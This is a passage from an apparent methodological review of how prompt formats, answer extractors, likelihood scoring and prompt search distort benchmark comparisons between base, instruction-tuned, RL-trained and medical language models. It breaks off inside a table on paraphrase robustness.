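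*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect rewards, lists three competing explanations: memorisation, a detail of the training algorithm that amplifies the model's existing habit of reasoning in computer code, and a general ability of strong models to gain from such rewards. The studies behind these explanations used different prompts as well as different models, which makes it harder to choose between the explanations.

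Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued in a 2025 essay that low baselines were widespread. They examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, three papers on rewarding a model for its own confidence, and the paper by Wang and colleagues. They compared the accuracy each paper reported before training with figures from Qwen's developers or from a standardised evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues. They found that most of the papers reported baselines so low that the size of the improvement was unclear. In several, the trained model did worse than the untrained model did when measured properly. They named unsuitable prompt formats as one likely cause, along with poor extraction of answers, sampling settings, limits on output length and the lack of worked examples.

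For *Spurious Rewards*, the reported baseline was about 49% and the standardised one was 64.3%. The 15-point difference would account for most of the gain from random rewards. Prompting also had a large effect in the paper by Wang and colleagues, which is reason for similar caution. Putting one solved example into the prompt, with no training, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 51.0% to 75.4% on MATH-500. This 24.4-point gain equals the one *Spurious Rewards* reports for reinforcement learning on one example. Wang and colleagues did check whether training had merely taught the model to put its answer in the required box. They used another language model to look for correct answers anywhere in the response, and the number of these also rose. This is evidence that the gain didn't come only from answer formatting, though the model might still have been recovering from an unsuitable prompt.

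One commenter on *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, the version of the essay on the forum LessWrong, found the 49% score believable because Qwen's developers had reported 55.4% with four worked examples. The authors replied that the 55.4% was for the full MATH dataset, and that two other papers put the model at about 64% on MATH-500.

The commenter's other objection was more serious. The essay had not retested the trained models, so a better evaluation might have added 15 points to every score, both before and after training, leaving the gains intact. The authors agreed that retesting everything would be ideal, but said that as far as they knew, the papers had not released their trained models. They mainly argued that a gain is poor evidence of better reasoning if changing the test settings can produce it too. The commenter came to think that the papers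 gave too little evidence for their conclusions, rather than that the conclusions were probably wrong.

If the prompt format raised every model's score equally, format and model would not interact. Wu and colleagues' results make this unlikely, since removing the template added more than 20 points to the base models' scores and almost nothing to those of the tuned Qwen models. But these tuned models were not the trained models from the seven papers, so the objection still holds for any particular gain.

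Later work supports a moderate version of the essay's criticism. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that several widely cited gains shrank substantially or vanished once they matched the prompts, number of attempts and dataset versions. They still consider this kind of training effective where a program can check the answers.

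### When tuned models lose points

An unsuitable test can also make instruction tuning look harmful. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) compared eight base models with their tuned versions on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of 20 attempts was right. The largest gaps were for Llama3-70B and the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.

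| Problems solved (%) | Zero-shot | Eight worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B, tuned | 58.2 | 91.5 |
| Llama3-70B, base | 90.8 | 95.4 |
| Tuned model's lead | −32.7 | −3.9 |
| Kimi-K2, tuned | 67.6 | 95.8 |
| Kimi-K2, base | 98.9 | 97.9 |
| Tuned model's lead | −31.2 | −2.1 |

These two tuned models do far better few-shot than zero-shot, but their few-shot results, which the paper describes as superior, are still slightly worse than those of their base versions. Across all eight pairs, the tuned model beat its base version in four few-shot comparisons and in only one zero-shot comparison.

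However, the researchers tested the two kinds of model differently. For the base models, they started each of the 20 attempts with a different first token, then used a small language model to pick out the answer. For the tuned models, they sampled 20 times at a temperature of 0.05, which is so low that the attempts are often nearly identical. They also required the tuned models to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, a strict data format.

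Varied attempts help a lot when one success is enough. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 20 independent attempts give it about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8²⁰), while 20 copies of the same attempt leave the chance at 20%. Munjal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try the same sampling method on both kinds of model.

The difference in decoding probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The paper describes the same decoding methods for all its experiments, yet adding worked examples raised the tuned Llama model's score from 58.2% to 91.5%. Something about the zero-shot prompt must have lowered its score. The JSON requirement is a likely candidate, because examples show a model what an acceptable reply looks like. If so, nearly identical attempts would have lowered the score further by repeating the same failure 20 times. The results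 are good evidence that the tuned models were sensitive to the prompt, but weak evidence that tuning had damaged their reasoning. To separate the two, an evaluator would have to run both kinds of model with both decoding methods and the same answer extractor.

The paper's results on MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations, warrant even more caution. Base models led in six of the eight pairs in the zero-shot test, but the table lists identical scores for the base versions of SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B in six of seven categories, which would be very unlikely for two different models.

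### Newer models

The problem persists in newer and larger models. In the GSM8K test, the tuned version of DeepSeek-V3.1, released in 2025, solved 69.9% of the problems zero-shot and 95.8% with worked examples. The base version solved about 97% with or without them. The caveats about decoding and JSON apply here too.

Asking a bare question, without a template, can put a tuned model at a disadvantage. Wu and colleagues tested Qwen3 this way on MATH-500, and the tuned 8-billion-parameter model scored 62.6% while its base version scored 70.8%. At 14 billion parameters, both scored 74.0%. In the same format, the tuned versions of Qwen3's predecessor, Qwen2.5, had scored higher than the base versions. A limit of 4,096 tokens per response may have contributed to the Qwen3 results, since tuned Qwen3 models can reason at length before answering.

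Qwen3 also responds to misleading rewards much as its predecessor did. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that training with incorrect rewards substantially improved Qwen3-8B but not comparable Llama and OLMo models, and attributes the gain to memorised test questions. Anyone testing such a model on an old benchmark therefore has to check for both memorised questions and an unsuitable template, because either can make a training stage look more useful than it was.

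All the models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier and have public weights. Munjal and colleagues chose open models because they needed the matching base versions, which developers of the strongest closed models generally don't release. Outside evaluators can still test how sensitive a closed model is to format, but they can't measure how much of its lead over its base version depends on the prompt.

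## Scoring answers in the same way for every model

The format of the response affects a comparison, as does the format of the prompt. Most evaluators who let a model write its answer use an answer extractor, a program that finds the final answer in the response and passes it to the scorer. If one model has learned to write its answers where the extractor searches and another hasn't, the first will score higher even when both give the same answers and the prompt suits both.

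### Format gain

*Same Answer, New Box* measured how large this effect can be. It compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, on multiple-choice benchmarks outside the mathematics rewarded in training. On a question about a runner's average speed, the base model Qwen2.5-7B ended its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The trained version ended by putting the letter B inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a frame around an answer. Both answers were right, but an extractor that accepts only boxed answers marked the base model wrong.

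The study scored the same stored responses twice, first with an extractor copied from public evaluation code (h) and then with its own fixed extractor (f). The fixed extractor accepts a clearly stated answer in the box or the text, and a response counts as wrong if this extractor finds no answer.

Reported gain = accuracy(trained, h) − accuracy(base, h)

Gain under the fixed extractor = accuracy(trained, f) − accuracy(base, f)

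Format gain = reported gain − gain under the fixed extractor

On 500 school science questions from ARC-Challenge, the reported gain was 30.6 points with a box-only extractor, and the gain with the fixed extractor was 9.8 points. The format gain was the difference, 20.8 points, or 68% of the reported gain. The same box-only extractor scored both models, so identical scoring code can be as unfair as an identical prompt.

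Other public extractors gave other gains on the same responses:

| Extractor | What it accepts | Gain from training (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH evaluation code, Open-Reasoner-Zero | The last boxed answer | +30.6 |
| The study's fixed extractor | A boxed answer or one clearly stated in the text | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | A boxed answer first, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| simple-evals | A line of the form "Answer: B" | −1.8 |

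Even 9.8 points is probably too high an estimate of the trained model's lead. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's responses but in only 7 of the trained model's. In 43 of those 56, Qwen's extractor found the correct letter, usually because the model had written out the whole option on its own line. Counting these answers as correct raises the base model's accuracy from 78.4% to 87.0%, which leaves the trained model 1 point ahead.

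The study then pooled results from MMLU, the harder MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge for four pairs of models with 7 billion parameters. It included a comparison only if the reported gain was clearly positive and the fixed extractor found answers in at least half of each model's responses, with the two models' rates within 20 points of each other. It calculated the format share by dividing the sum of the format gains by the sum of the reported gains, which kept comparisons with tiny gains from dominating. Over 46 comparisons, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with the fixed one. The format share was 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 87%. Including every comparison with a nonzero reported gain lowered the share to 75%.

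This happened because the base models put their answers in a box less often. Of the responses in which the fixed extractor found an answer, 29.5% of the base models' and 66.9% of the trained models' contained a box. On the mathematics sets MATH-500 and GSM8K, both kinds of model boxed nearly all their answers, and the format gain with box-only extractors was close to zero.

The fixed extractor could itself have produced the result, so the study also used two language models to read 2,720 of the responses and a third to settle disagreements. The models were not given the correct answer or the name of the model that wrote the response. Their answers gave a format share of 77%. Where the fixed extractor found a letter, they chose the same one in 98.6% of responses. They also found answers that it had missed, and those were correct more often for the trained models. The sample is too small to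 tell whether 77% and 82% really differ, and no person has read the responses.

### Where the 82% does not apply

The result did not hold for the one larger pair with enough gains to analyse, Qwen2.5-32B and its DAPO-trained version, where the format share was 2.1%, with an interval from about −19% to 20%. Under a rule set before the study, a share below 40% on this pair would limit the main result to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. The 32B base model boxed 99.2% of its answers when the prompt asked for a box, and the trained model rarely used one when the prompt did not, so the two wrote their answers in similar places. This pair also had a different developer and training recipe, so size may not be the reason.

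The share also depends on the prompt. It was 79% when the prompt asked for a boxed letter and 86% when it didn't. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B and one of its trained versions on MMLU, those two prompts gave 88% and 86%, but a pilot with a third prompt gave 31%. With the third prompt, the fixed extractor found no answer in 45% of the base model's responses, so most of the remaining gain came from stating an answer at all. The formula counts such a gain as better answering, although an evaluator interested in knowledge might attribute it to format. Format gain therefore covers answers that an extractor misses, but not answers that a model never gives because the prompt doesn't suit it.

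In another pilot, on a Llama-3.1-8B pair, the fixed extractor failed because training had moved the model's answers away from the places the extractor searched, the reverse of what happened with the Qwen models. Over 100 questions, the extractor found answers in 80 of the base model's responses but only 53 of the trained model's, so training appeared to lower accuracy by 19 points. Among responses where the extractor found an answer, the trained model was slightly more accurate, at 75.5% against 73.8%. The box-only MATH extractor showed zero change because it could not find either model's answers.

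*Same Answer, New Box* does not break down any published gain. It generated responses with its own prompts and applied box-first extractors to benchmarks for which developers mostly don't use them. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MMLU, the developers of SimpleRL-Zoo reported a gain of 18.6 points. On the study's responses to the boxed-letter prompt, the same pair gained 31.8 points with the box-only extractor, gained 3.8 with the fixed one and lost 12.2 with Qwen's. None of these matches the published figure, so the 82% can't be used to correct it. Format gains could still be part of many published results. The study found 17 results of this kind in 18 recent releases, and in at least 13 the developers had extracted the answers from generated text.

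### Three ways to score multiple choice

An evaluator can avoid extraction altogether by scoring the likelihood of the options, as Trott and colleagues did with the two locations in their stories. The option with the highest probability counts as the model's answer. *Improving Instruct Models for Free* (2025) gives a general rule, which is to choose the option c with the largest value of

P(c | prompt) / N(c)

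where N(c) is a correction for biases in the probabilities, or simply 1. Length is one such bias when the options are phrases, because every additional token multiplies the probability by another number below 1. A common remedy is to average the log-probability over the tokens.

In constrained decoding, the model writes an answer, but the program blocks every token that could not be part of a permitted answer. If the permitted answers are single letters and the program always picks the most probable token, the result is the same as comparing the letters' probabilities. The two methods can give different results on longer answers, because constrained decoding fixes each token before choosing the next.

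With free generation, the model writes whatever it likes and an extractor finds the answer.

| Method | Models it favours, compared with the other methods | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the options | Base models, and others that don't reliably write an answer in the required form | The model may have been about to write something else |
| Constrained decoding | Models that can pick the right answer but put it in the wrong form | It prevents reasoning before the answer |
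| Free generation | Instruction-tuned models, especially those trained to reason first or to use the expected answer form | The extractor may miss one model's answers more often |

The choice of scoring method can change a ranking, as in Kung and Peng's experiment, where T0 overtook TK-Instruct once both could produce only permitted labels. Evaluators may also switch methods without noticing. The default MMLU test in lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open testing program, scores likelihoods, while its default MMLU-Pro test extracts answers from generated text. The two tests therefore differ in scoring method as well as difficulty.

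"Likelihood" can also mean quite different tests. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* turned each option of 88,910 multiple-choice questions into a full statement, such as "The type of water formation formed by clouds is" followed by the option. A model's choice was the statement with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is per token. The researchers compared these choices with ordinary prompted answers from 95 models with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters.

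Accuracy on the statements rose slowly with model size, and instruction tuning barely affected it. Prompted accuracy rose steeply with size. Small models often did worse when prompted than on the statements, and large models did much better. Prompted accuracy overtook accuracy on the statements at a smaller size for instruction-tuned models than for base models. An evaluator would therefore see little benefit from instruction tuning if they ranked statements, but a large benefit if they read prompted answers.

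The researchers think tuning mainly improves a model's ability to turn what it already finds probable into an answer. But statement ranking may also be too blunt to detect new knowledge. The best and second-best statements usually had almost the same perplexity, so small differences in wording could decide the choice. For the prompted scores, the extractor counted a response that named several options as an error, for instance when a model repeated the list, which may have lowered base models' scores.

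In a control experiment, the researchers showed 51 models each question with the full list of options and then scored the options, as most likelihood benchmarks do. These scores rose with model size about as steeply as prompted accuracy did. Leaving out the list of options therefore seems to matter more than reading probabilities instead of text. Standard likelihood scoring removes the extractor, but the model still has to recognise the prompt as a multiple-choice question.

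### When the model was about to write something else

Likelihood scoring always produces an answer, even if the model would have written none of the options. Suppose that after the prompt a model gives "The" a probability of 0.97, B 0.006, A 0.002, and C and D 0.001 each. The four letters total 0.01, and the scorer rescales them to sum to 1, so B appears to have a probability of 0.6. The model would almost certainly have written a sentence instead, which might have named a different option.

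*My Answer is C* (2024) found that the most probable first letter poorly predicted what instruction-tuned models went on to write, particularly on sensitive questions they might refuse to answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) found written answers more robust to prompt changes than first-letter answers, except in one model, Mistral, where the two agreed. The mismatch can be small when the prompt calls for a letter. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) asked image-capable, instruction-tuned models for a single capital letter, and the written answer matched the most probable option in 96.6% of about 537,000 records. That is reassuring for tuned models tested this way, but the study included no base models.

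In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a check that needs no answer key. They add up the probabilities of the options' first tokens, call the total the option mass, and treat a median option mass below one half as a warning. In the example above, the option mass would be 0.01. Their test prompt quoted a reading question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then asked how many of 100 readers would get it right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted replies. In one case, Qwen3-4B put nearly all its probability on the letter A, which answered the quoted question. The five numbers together had a probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹², but the scorer still produced a forecast.

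Across three Qwen3 models, such forecasts were no better than chance at separating readers who answered correctly from those who didn't. Their AUC, the probability that a correct case receives a higher forecast than an incorrect one, was 0.49. When the researchers began the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the AUC rose to 0.62, and the median option mass rose above one half in all nine models. Low option mass does not always ruin a score, though. In another test, the relative probabilities of "True" and "False" predicted quite well whether a model's answer was right, even though their combined probability was almost zero.

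Small details at the end of a prompt can determine what a likelihood scorer measures. Guo and colleagues found that tuned Mistral and Falcon models often assigned the highest probability to a space or line break, because their chat templates left out a final separator. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* reports the opposite problem in several base models, which often stopped without answering if the prompt ended in a space, while tuned models handled the space well. Adding or removing that space for every model may therefore help one group and harm the other.

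### Rigid scoring and prompt sensitivity

If scorers miss answers in some formats, models will look more sensitive to prompts than they are. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this explains much of the sensitivity that earlier studies reported. They tested seven instruction-tuned models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each. They first scored the models conventionally, using likelihood for multiple-choice questions and fixed matching rules for written answers. They then compared this with scoring by an LLM judge, a language model given the question, the correct answer and the response, and asked whether the two answers match.

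On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the judge scored the answers, the standard deviation was half a point. Model rankings also became more consistent. The table gives the average rank correlation between templates for the four open models, where 1 again means identical rankings.

| Benchmark | Likelihood scoring | LLM judge |
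|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Three students checked 600 answers from each benchmark, and their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's. A second judge from another developer gave almost the same results on ARC-Challenge. Rule-based scoring could also work well if the rules were flexible enough. On the MATH benchmark, the conventional scorer recognised equivalent mathematical expressions, and its rankings were about as consistent as the judge's.

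This is good evidence that conventional scoring exaggerated the sensitivity of these models. On multiple-choice questions, however, likelihood scoring uses probabilities while the judge evaluates written text, so some of the improvement may come from letting models write. Gemma-2's lowest score, 25%, is what random guessing would give with four options, and some templates asked for a sentence such as "I have chosen option" followed by the choice, so a letter might not have been the natural first token. Scoring the same written responses with both a strict extractor and a judge would separate the effect of the scoring method from the effect of having models write their answers.

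Results were still sensitive to the prompt template when the judge scored the answers. The correlation of 0.50 on GPQA Diamond still means the rankings were unstable, though four models give only a rough estimate. The students gave the answers from all twelve templates the same verdict, right or wrong, on only 52% of the GPQA questions they checked. A model's average accuracy can stay stable even when the questions it gets right change from one template to another.

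The study also included no base models, so it can't show how much of the gap between base and tuned models comes from scoring. A judge can help when a base model writes a correct answer in an unexpected form, but not when the model never writes a correct answer.

LLM judges and extractors also make errors. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) compared automatic methods with human readers in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*. Rule-based extraction often underestimated models' performance, while language models used as extractors sometimes solved the question themselves or overlooked contradictory answers. Overlooking contradictions makes a comparison unfair if one model contradicts itself more often than the other. Incoherent text causes similar problems for safety judges.

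### Checking the scoring

An evaluator can find most of these problems without rerunning any model if the responses were saved. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) sets a good example by storing the prompt, the raw output, the extracted answer and whether extraction succeeded for every model and question. It also counts failed extractions as wrong. Dropping them would let a model score higher by leaving hard questions unanswered.

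The first thing to report is the extraction rate, the percentage of responses in which the extractor finds an answer, separately for each model and prompt. In *Same Answer, New Box*, it was about 4% for the base model Mistral-7B with the box-only MATH extractor and roughly 80% with Qwen's. The rate also limits how far extraction failures could change a score:

Lowest possible accuracy = correct answers / questions

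Highest possible accuracy = (correct answers + responses with no extracted answer) / questions

With the fixed extractor on ARC-Challenge, the base model had 392 correct answers and 56 failed extractions out of 500, so its accuracy is between 78.4% and 89.6%. The trained model had 441 correct answers and 7 failed extractions, so its accuracy is between 88.2% and 89.6%. The ranges overlap, so these results alone don't show that the trained model answered better, despite its 9.8-point lead. This assumes the extractor was right whenever it found an answer.

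Running a second extractor on the stored responses partly tests that assumption. The second extractor should accept every form in which either model states its answers, and the evaluator should name both extractors and report the lead under each. If the lead changes much, the evaluator should read the responses on which the extractors disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence when the extractors share a rule, as the MATH and Open-Reasoner-Zero extractors do.

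Finally, a person should read a random sample of responses from each model, without knowing which model wrote them or what the correct answers are. This person could follow the instructions that *Same Answer, New Box* gave its language-model readers, which were to report the last answer the response gives to the question, ignore any further questions the model has added, and record "none" if the response commits to no single option. Reading can expose faults that a high extraction rate hides. When Open-Reasoner-Zero's extractor found no box, it returned the whole response, and the study's scorer then used the first character, so a response that began with "Answer" was scored as A.

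The sample has to be large enough to reveal a difference that matters. If a reader finds no errors in 60 responses from one model, the true error rate could still be about 5% (0.95⁶⁰ is roughly 0.05). A sample of that size is enough to support a 20-point lead, but not a 3-point one.

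## Choosing prompts for each model and averaging over prompts

Finding the best prompt for each model and averaging over many formats require an evaluator to run many prompts. Both policies depend heavily on how the evaluator chooses those prompts.

### A separate search for each model

Developers often train a general model further on medical articles and then report higher scores on medical exam questions. Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, compared ten such medical language models with their parents. Five of the parents were base models and five were instruction-tuned, though the paper calls them all "base models". For each model and each dataset, the researchers took these steps:

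1. They drew ten prompt formats at random from a list of possible headings, separators, letter cases and option markers, and added one format written by hand. The method comes from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*.
2. They drew ten sets of three worked examples from the dataset's training questions.
3. They ran the model with all 11 × 10 = 110 combinations on up to 500 validation questions, which were separate from the test questions.
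4. They kept the combination with the highest validation accuracy and used it for the test.

For zero-shot prompting they searched only the 11 formats. Instruction-tuned models received the chosen format inside their usual conversational layout.

To decide whether a lead was larger than chance, the researchers used a paired bootstrap. They drew questions at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, to make a new set of the same size, and calculated the difference between the two models' accuracies on it. They did this 10,000 times. If the middle 95% of the differences lay entirely above zero, they counted a win for the medical model on that dataset. If it lay entirely below zero, they counted a win for the parent, and anything else was a tie. The method is paired because both models are scored on the same questions in each new set, so a set with more easy questions tends to raise both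 accuracies.

| Share of comparisons (%) | Medical model won | Tie | Parent won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, zero-shot | 9.0 | 56.2 | 34.8 |
| Medical knowledge, three examples | 12.4 | 49.4 | 38.2 |
| Clinical notes, zero-shot | 28.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Clinical notes, three examples | 26.7 | 16.7 | 56.7 |
| Medical knowledge, after fine-tuning on the task | 53.8 | 46.2 | 0 |
| Clinical notes, after fine-tuning on the task | 6.7 | 90.7 | 2.7 |

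The medical knowledge results cover only seven of the ten models, because the other three had already been trained on those datasets. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, covered only those seven models and did not include clinical notes, so its totals differ slightly.

With prompts chosen separately for each model, most medical models were no better than their parents. But a tie doesn't show that two models are equal. The smallest medical knowledge test had 100 questions. If exactly one of the two models is right on 20 of them, one model must lead by about 9 points for the confidence interval to exclude zero, so a gain of one or two points would almost always count as a tie.

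The fine-tuning results suggest that the medical models had a small advantage. The researchers gave both models in each pair the same training, on a dataset's own training questions, before testing them. On medical knowledge, the medical models then led by 1.6 points on average and never lost. These results exclude the small MMLU datasets, so they don't cover exactly the same questions as the prompting results. On clinical notes, which are closer to hospital work, nine out of ten comparisons were ties.

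### A search for one model only

Jeong and colleagues also measured the effect of choosing a prompt to suit the new model and giving the same prompt to its parent. The effect was clearest for Clinical-Camel-70B, a medical version of the base model Llama-2-70B. With three worked examples and a separate prompt search for each model, Clinical-Camel won on none of 11 medical knowledge datasets and lost on four (36.4%). When both models used the prompt chosen for Clinical-Camel, it won on six (54.5%) and lost on none.

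The prompts hardly differed. On one set of clinical questions, the format chosen for Clinical-Camel put the word "Question" between double asterisks and followed it with an equals sign, while the one chosen for Llama put three hash marks before the word and a colon after it. The instruction was identical, but the worked examples could also differ.

Across all seven models, the zero-shot win rate on medical knowledge rose from 9.0% (8 of 89 comparisons) to 74.2% (66 of 89) when the researchers chose the prompt for the medical model only and also stopped testing for statistical significance. Without the test there are practically no ties, so even two equally good models would each win about half the time. If the original 50 ties had split evenly, the medical models would have won 33 comparisons, or 37%. By this rough estimate, about half of the increase comes from dropping the test and the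 rest from choosing the prompt for the medical model only.

Dropping the test can by itself reverse a conclusion. With each model still using its own prompt, dropping the test raised the win rate of LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model that also reads images, from 12.5% to 62.5%. Several of the image datasets had only 25 test questions.

### What a search can get wrong

One objection to searching for a prompt is that the result is no longer zero-shot. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that someone in a "truly" zero-shot situation may have no validation questions to search with. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) made the same objection to few-shot results in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*. They tried two ways of choosing prompts without extra labelled examples. On average, both did only slightly better than choosing at random and far worse than choosing with the extra examples. They concluded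 that earlier work had greatly overestimated what models could learn from a few examples.

This matters most for the absolute scores. The comparison between the models can still be fair if both use the same validation questions, but it then measures how well each performs for someone who has labelled questions and time to search for a prompt.

A search can also pick a prompt by luck. The medical study chose among 110 combinations using between 11 and 33 validation questions for each of the nine MMLU datasets. If all 110 were equally good, each with a 70% chance of getting any question right, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would get all 11 questions right in the smallest set would be 89% (1 − (1 − 0.7¹¹)¹¹⁰). Real results are less independent, since every combination was tested on the same questions, but the winner could still easily be an ordinary prompt.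 Its test score isn't inflated, because the test questions are new, but another draw of validation questions might have selected a different prompt with a different test score. The bootstrap keeps the chosen prompt fixed, so its intervals leave out this uncertainty and are probably too narrow.

Aali and colleagues report a case in which searching for a better prompt lowered a model's score. On MMLU-Pro, one of their automatic methods had 35 questions for building prompts and 35 for validating them, although it is meant for at least 200. Llama 3.3 70B scored 56.5% with the resulting prompt, down from 64.7% with the standard one. The same method, with the same amount of data, raised Qwen3 4B from 44.9% to 68.6%. An evaluator who used only the prompts from this search would place Qwen 12 points above Llama, which is about 18 times its size, although Qwen scored 20 points lower with the standard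 prompt. Evaluators can guard against this by keeping the standard prompt among the candidates and validating the final choice on enough questions.

Equal budgets don't guarantee equally good searches, either. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, two of the search methods could not confirm that any new prompt was better, so they returned the original. Prompt tuning done before the comparison also matters. When a medical model's developers had recommended a format for multiple-choice questions, Jeong and colleagues kept it and searched only the ten sets of worked examples. BioMistral-7B had such a format, and it was the only medical model that beat its parent on medical knowledge both with and without worked examples. A small search may be enough when the developers have already done most of the prompt tuning.

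The opposite happened with BioMedGPT-LM-7B, whose developers had published few details about prompting. On clinical notes it often refused to answer or wrote irrelevant text, even with the best format the search found. On medical knowledge with three examples it lost 92.3% of its comparisons, but after fine-tuning on the task it won 75% and lost none. Probably none of the formats the search could choose from suited this model.

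A prompt search can also fix a scoring fault, which then looks like better reasoning. Sadjoli and colleagues describe a problem about planting trees whose answer is 91. One model reached 91 but ended with "Therefore, Tom has 91 trees left after 10 years", and the extractor took the last number, 10. The optimized prompt instructed the model to highlight its final answer at the end, and the same reasoning was then marked correct. The model's accuracy on the whole dataset rose from 81.3% to 93.0%, though some of that gain may reflect better answers. Evaluators should fix the extractor before they search, or the search will favor the models whose answers the extractor misses most often.

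Choosing prompts separately for each model also does not remove every difference in training history. Clinical-Camel's medical training included ordinary chat conversations, which its parent, Llama-2-70B, was not trained on. On clinical notes, Clinical-Camel won 87.5% of its zero-shot comparisons, but Jeong and colleagues warn that this may overstate its advantage because Llama-2-70B may not reliably answer without examples. With three examples, Clinical-Camel won none, although only three of the eight datasets were short enough for that test.

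A large search may not always be necessary. In Aali and colleagues' tests, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised average accuracy across all models and benchmarks from 61.4% to 66.2%. Two automatic methods that also searched for worked examples reached 66.3%. But all six models were instruction-tuned, and a base model may need the examples much more.

The last objection is that most users never search for a prompt. To say what results they will get, an evaluator needs to test many ordinary prompts.

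### Estimating scores over many prompts

Running 100 prompt templates in full takes 100 times as much compute as running one. PromptEval, the method in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, estimates all 100 scores from a small sample of the answers. With 1,000 questions, running every template in full would produce 100,000 answers. The compute for two single-prompt runs would produce only 2,000, or 20 per template. Twenty answers are far too few to score a template directly, since the standard error would be about 10 points, so PromptEval combines information from all the templates and questions.

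The evaluator first spreads the sample evenly, so that each template and each question appears about equally often. The next step is to fit a model of the chance that an answer is correct. Its simplest form is the Rasch model, which educational testers use to separate the ability of students from the difficulty of questions. In PromptEval, the template takes the place of the student:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(t − d))

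Here t measures how well the template works for the language model under test, and d measures how hard the question is. When t equals d, the chance of a correct answer is 50%, and when t is larger by 1, it is 73%. The formula adjusts for templates that received mostly hard questions. More elaborate versions predict t from the template's text, so that results for one template help estimate t for similar ones.

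The evaluator then fills in the answers that nobody ran:

Estimated template score = (correct answers observed + predicted chances for the other questions) / all questions

Sorting the 100 estimated scores gives the distribution. About 5 of the 100 templates score below the 5% quantile, the 50% quantile is the median, and the 95% quantile is close to the top. The researchers checked their estimates against complete MMLU results for 15 open models, each with 100 templates, and found the estimated quantiles accurate with about as much evaluation as two single-prompt runs. Estimating the median took fewer answers than estimating the extreme quantiles.

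The simple formula assumes that a template helps or harms every question by the same amount on the scale of t and d. This assumption fails if, for example, a layout causes trouble only when the options are long. The estimates for that template then depend on which questions were sampled. The evaluator also has to fit the formula separately for each language model, because there was little agreement between models in the MMLU data on which templates worked best for a subject.

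Averaging a model's scores across formats is different from combining its answers. *Mind Your Format* (2024) proposes combining a model's predictions from several formats into one answer per question, which raised average performance and made it depend less on the choice of format. This is useful to someone building a product, but the resulting score doesn't show how well the model does for a user who writes a single prompt, because the combined answers are better than those from a typical single format.

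### Which formats to include

PromptEval's developers acknowledge that the main difficulty shifts from choosing a single prompt to choosing the set of templates. A hundred templates can all share the style of one model. *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (2024) tested older OpenAI models on MMLU questions in different formats, including Markdown (a light markup for headings and lists) and JSON.

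| MMLU accuracy (%) | Markdown | JSON |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (1106-preview) | 81.2 | 73.9 |
| GPT-3.5 (0613) | 50.0 | 59.7 |
| GPT-4's lead | +31.2 | +14.2 |

An evaluator who wrote twenty Markdown templates might find a lead of about 31 points with nearly all of them. The narrow spread would make the result look robust, even though JSON templates would have halved the lead. Likewise, a base model may fail on all of a hundred rewordings of a chat prompt, because they are all still chat prompts.

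To avoid this, an evaluator can divide the formats into families, such as few-shot completion, zero-shot completion and chat, and include the native format of every model in the comparison. The evaluator assigns each family a weight before anyone sees the results. Equal weights are reasonable unless the claim is about deployed behavior. The evaluator should also report the lead within each family, because an average can hide the fact that different models lead in different families. Small features of the format need to vary too, because *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the separator between worked examples can shift accuracy by 30 points.

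Who writes the prompts also matters. *One prompt is not enough* had language models from three developers write 15 instructions each for every task, removed near-duplicates, and checked that the rest made sense. Instructions written by people gave broadly similar score distributions. Because a model might have seen some of the paraphrases in training, *State of What Art?* repeated its analysis with instructions that people had written after the models were trained. The models were still inconsistent.

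### Do rankings survive paraphrase?

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested 23 models on three benchmarks before and after rewording the questions, which the studies of format left unchanged. A Llama model replaced words with synonyms in one version and changed the sentence structure in another, for instance by turning active sentences into passive ones. They used Kendall's tau to compare the models' rankings before and after rewording.

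| | Average drop, synonyms | Tau, synonyms | Average drop, structure | Tau, structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy, %) | 7.7 | 0.98 | 1.6 | 0.99 |
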